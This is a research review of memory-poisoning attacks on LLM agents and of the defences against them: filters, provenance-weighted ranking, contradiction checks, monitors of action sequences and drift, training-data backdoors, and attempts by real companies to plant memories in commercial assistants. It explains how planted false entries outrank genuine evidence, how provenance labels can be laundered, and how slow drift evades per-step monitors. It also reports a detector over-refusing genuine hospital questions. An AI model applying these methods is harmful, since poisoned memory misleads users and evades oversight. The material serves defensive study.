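Many defences look for instructions to the model, such as text on a web page telling it to ignore its user. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured both kinds of error for the four-stage filter in Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's company. The filter checks each entry's format, searches for passwords and personal data, applies rules for known attack phrases, and uses a language model to judge the entry.

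Dong's group tried a simpler method, asking GPT-4o to flag any input that might carry a risk. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless text each method flagged.

| Check | Attack | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, all four stages | Instructions hidden in tool results | 83% | 3.5% |
| ProtectAI's detector | Instructions hidden in tool results | 66% | 42.8% |
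| GPT-4o, general warning | MINJA, MIMIC-III | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, general warning | MINJA, eICU | 90% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, general warning | MINJA, shopping | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, general warning | MINJA, multiple choice | 32% | 4% |

The first two rows use harmless sentences chosen because they contain words typical of attacks, so these rows overstate the errors on ordinary text. ProtectAI's detector flagged 3.9% of everyday instructions, and Aegis flagged 0.1%. The other rows use only 50 harmless questions each.

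Given the same request, the same model refused two-thirds of the genuine questions on one hospital data set and 6% on the other. A designer who tuned the check on eICU would have had no warning of this difference. A more specific request, which described the trick used on the hospital agents, caught 97% of attacks on those agents and none on the other two. Dong and colleagues do not report its false-rejection rate.

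Karunanidhi then tried plain false statements. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. One said the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. Karunanidhi did not tune the exchanges against the system. The filter let all 360 through. Even a perfect detector of instructions would have done the same, because the exchanges contained no instructions, and nothing in their text showed that they were false.

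The agent read 15 entries per question. On average three of them were poisoned, and a poisoned entry ranked first every time. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, although poisoned entries made up only 1.2% of the stored conversations. An attacker who adjusted their wording to suit the retrieval system could presumably do more damage.

### Ranking memories by their source

Since the filter cannot recognise a false statement, Aegis also uses provenance when it ranks entries. Leaving out terms for age, past usefulness and other details, an entry's rank depends on

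$$\text{rank score}(m)=w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\text{trust}(m)$$

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for web pages, tool results and other untrusted sources. An untrusted entry can outrank one from the user only if its similarity to the question is higher by more than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

Aegis originally used weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, which made this margin 0.175. The false statements repeated the questions' wording, so they scored 0.32 higher on similarity than the genuine evidence and still ranked above it. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544.

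| Contents of the memory | Trust weight | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine conversations only | 0 | 85.0% |
| With false statements | 0 | 30.0% |
| With false statements | 0.15 | 31.7% |
| With false statements | 0.35 | 47.5% |
| With false statements and harmless untrusted entries | 0 | 31.7% |
| With false statements and harmless untrusted entries | 0.35 | 70.0% |
| No false statements, but the evidence is untrusted | 0 | 85.8% |
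| No false statements, but the evidence is untrusted | 0.35 | 4.2% |

The harmless entries in the fifth and sixth rows never contained the answer, so some of the improvement to 70% came from removing them. In the last row, the correct answer had entered the memory through an untrusted source, such as a web page, and the higher weight kept that evidence out of the results for all 120 questions. In nearly all of its wrong answers, the agent said it did not know, which is safer than repeating a falsehood but makes the memory useless for those questions.

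The value of the higher weight depends on where the answers come from. Suppose 10% of questions need untrusted evidence, and the higher weight does no harm to the others when nobody attacks. Going by the figures for false statements alone, raising the weight helps overall only if an attacker targets more than about 38% of questions. An agent that mostly remembers what its user has said needs little untrusted evidence, so it would benefit at a lower rate of attack, while a research assistant that learns from the web would lose most of what it has learned.

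Karunanidhi concludes that no weight can both resist such an attacker and keep genuine untrusted evidence. But the experiments tried only two weights, and a margin just above 0.32 might do better than either. Karunanidhi instead proposes capping how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this. The cap would have to be tight, since a limit of three among 15 entries would still admit all three false statements. Even if the limit were one, a false statement would take the only place, because it resembles the question more closely than genuine untrusted evidence does.

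An attacker can also aim for false rejections. By getting genuine information labelled as untrusted, they can make an agent with the higher weight forget it. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related attack on a defence that writes its own rules after each harmful episode. The attacker provokes a real incident, and the defence learns a rule that keeps blocking legitimate work. The rule still stops the original attack, so it would count as a success in a test that measures only attacks stopped.

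Provenance also works only while the label stays attached. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an attacker can disguise an untrusted origin by having the agent summarise the text or a trusted tool repeat it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows poison from session to session, records how often this kind of copying happens. An agent that acts on a false entry may write a new entry about what it did, and it may copy the claim into other entries when it rewrites them. Deleting the original leaves the copies, so to undo the damage the system needs a record of which entries the agent had read when it wrote each new one.

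*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* tests a further check just before the agent acts. The system keeps the origin of each memory in records the model doesn't write, and compares it with the risk of the action. The building firm's assistant could then use an outside email to answer a question about delivery times, but not to approve a payment. The system can therefore have a loose threshold for storing information and a strict one for the few actions that could do serious harm.

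### Contradiction, confirmation and age

A system could also compare a new entry with those already in memory. If the memory lists 20 playlists for a user, a new entry listing 15 stands out. But people do delete playlists, and the memory has to reflect such changes. In LongMemEval, 78 of the 500 questions test whether the agent has updated facts that changed during the conversations. A rule that rejected every contradictory entry would keep the old answer each time. It would also block corrections to a false entry that was stored first. The studies by Dong's group, Sunil's group and Karunanidhi do not evaluate such a rule, so its false-rejection rate on real conversations remains unknown.

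An agent can settle a contradiction by asking the user, who knows how many playlists there are and can answer in a few seconds. Confirmation works less well for facts the user can't check, or in a shared memory where one of the users is the attacker. People may also approve requests without reading them if the agent asks about every note. Some products instead let users inspect the memory afterwards. Microsoft (2026) advises people who use its Copilot assistant to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but doesn't report how many planted entries people find or how many genuine ones they delete.

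The defence tested by Sunil's group also lowers the trust score of entries as they get older. If trust halves every 30 days and the threshold is 0.5, an entry that starts at 1.0 falls below the threshold after a month. This limits how long a planted entry remains usable, but it discards a record of a patient's allergy just as quickly. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant an entry shortly before the victim uses the agent. Sunil's experiment can't show how useful ageing is, because the first run stored nothing that could age and the simulated retrieval check in the second removed no entries.

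*DriftGuard* (2026) scores each retrieved entry by its influence on the agent's behaviour instead of by its wording, which could expose a false statement that reads normally. RONI similarly measured how much a message damaged a spam filter. Useful memories also change the agent's behaviour, so the score has to separate harmful influence from helpful influence. When the facts have genuinely changed, a correct new entry may have the largest influence.

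### Slow drift and delayed effects

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina followed agents through 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In an article in Stuff, the researchers report that slow drift and backdoor triggers could escape checks of individual steps and became visible only in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and then less so before the attack took effect, so fading warning signs didn't mean the danger had passed. The article doesn't report detection rates for each attack or how often genuine sessions caused alarms.

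Slow drift is hard to detect one step at a time. Suppose each genuine step gets a suspicion score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an attacker raises the mean to 0.5, and the scores are independent. The designer wants false alarms in at most 1% of 50-step sessions. A threshold on single steps must be about 3.5, and it catches only about 6% of attacks. A threshold on the sum of all 50 scores catches 89%, for the same reason that averaging over many rounds exposes a small, repeated push in distributed training.

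Adding up scores doesn't help against a planted entry that does nothing until a trigger appears, because every earlier step looks normal. *Hidden in Memory* studies this kind of attack, in which a document or web page leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user, which resurfaces several conversations later. The summed score would also rise if the user's habits gradually changed.

*Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) examines the order of an agent's actions. In the systems studied, attacks that used email to send data out could succeed only if the agent looked up a stored fact before sending the message. A monitor can detect that sequence without interpreting the text. But an agent may take the same two steps in its normal work, such as when it looks up a client's address before emailing them, so the false-rejection rate will depend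 on what that work is.

### Why a small percentage can still be too much

Attackers can also poison language models during training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study of backdoors by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model.

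A limit stated as a percentage of the data allows more poisoned documents as the data set grows, but the number an attacker needs stays the same. Suppose the attacker needs 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each. They make up about 0.004% of the smallest data set and 0.0001% of the largest. If a developer tolerates poison up to 0.001% of the data, the limit is 60 documents in the smallest data set, which is too few for the attack to work, and 2,600 in the largest, which is about ten times what the attacker needs.

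Kloft and Laskov's limit on displacement depends on the attacker's share of the data, because genuine data keep pulling the average back. A backdoor uses a pattern that hardly ever occurs in genuine text, so clean documents may do little to counteract it, which would explain why adding more of them doesn't help much. The designer would then have to limit the number of poisoned documents that get through. If 250 are enough, the filter must stop more than 75% of them when an attacker submits 1,000, and more than 97.5% when an attacker submits 10,000.

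For an agent's memory, too, limiting how many entries one source can contribute on one subject makes more sense than limiting that source's share of the whole memory. Karunanidhi's false statements made up 1.2% of the stored conversations, but they succeeded because there were three for each question. If each memory held ten times as many unrelated conversations, their share would drop to about 0.12%, but the agent would probably still retrieve all three. Karunanidhi also cites PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on document collections that succeeded about 90% of the time with five false texts per question.

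The training result comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters, so applying it to much larger models is an extrapolation. It also covers only backdoor attacks. An attacker who wants a model to misstate a well-known fact has to compete with the genuine documents about that fact, so the proportion of poisoned data may matter more in that case.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in commercial assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prepared prompt, which also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. All the senders were real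 businesses, and some used free tools marketed as a way to promote websites to AI assistants.

Microsoft published these findings in February 2026. They document attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many assistants stored the text or gave biased advice as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. These attempts are cruder than the attacks in the experiments because each one contains an explicit instruction to remember something. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", but does not say how many harmless links this would flag.

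The attempts also expose a weakness in scoring by source. The prepared request arrives as if the user had typed it, and a system like Aegis trusts the user's messages more than it trusts a web page. To assign the right label, the assistant would have to record that the words came from a link. Even then, it would still need to ask the user, because some people click such a button because they want the assistant to remember the site.
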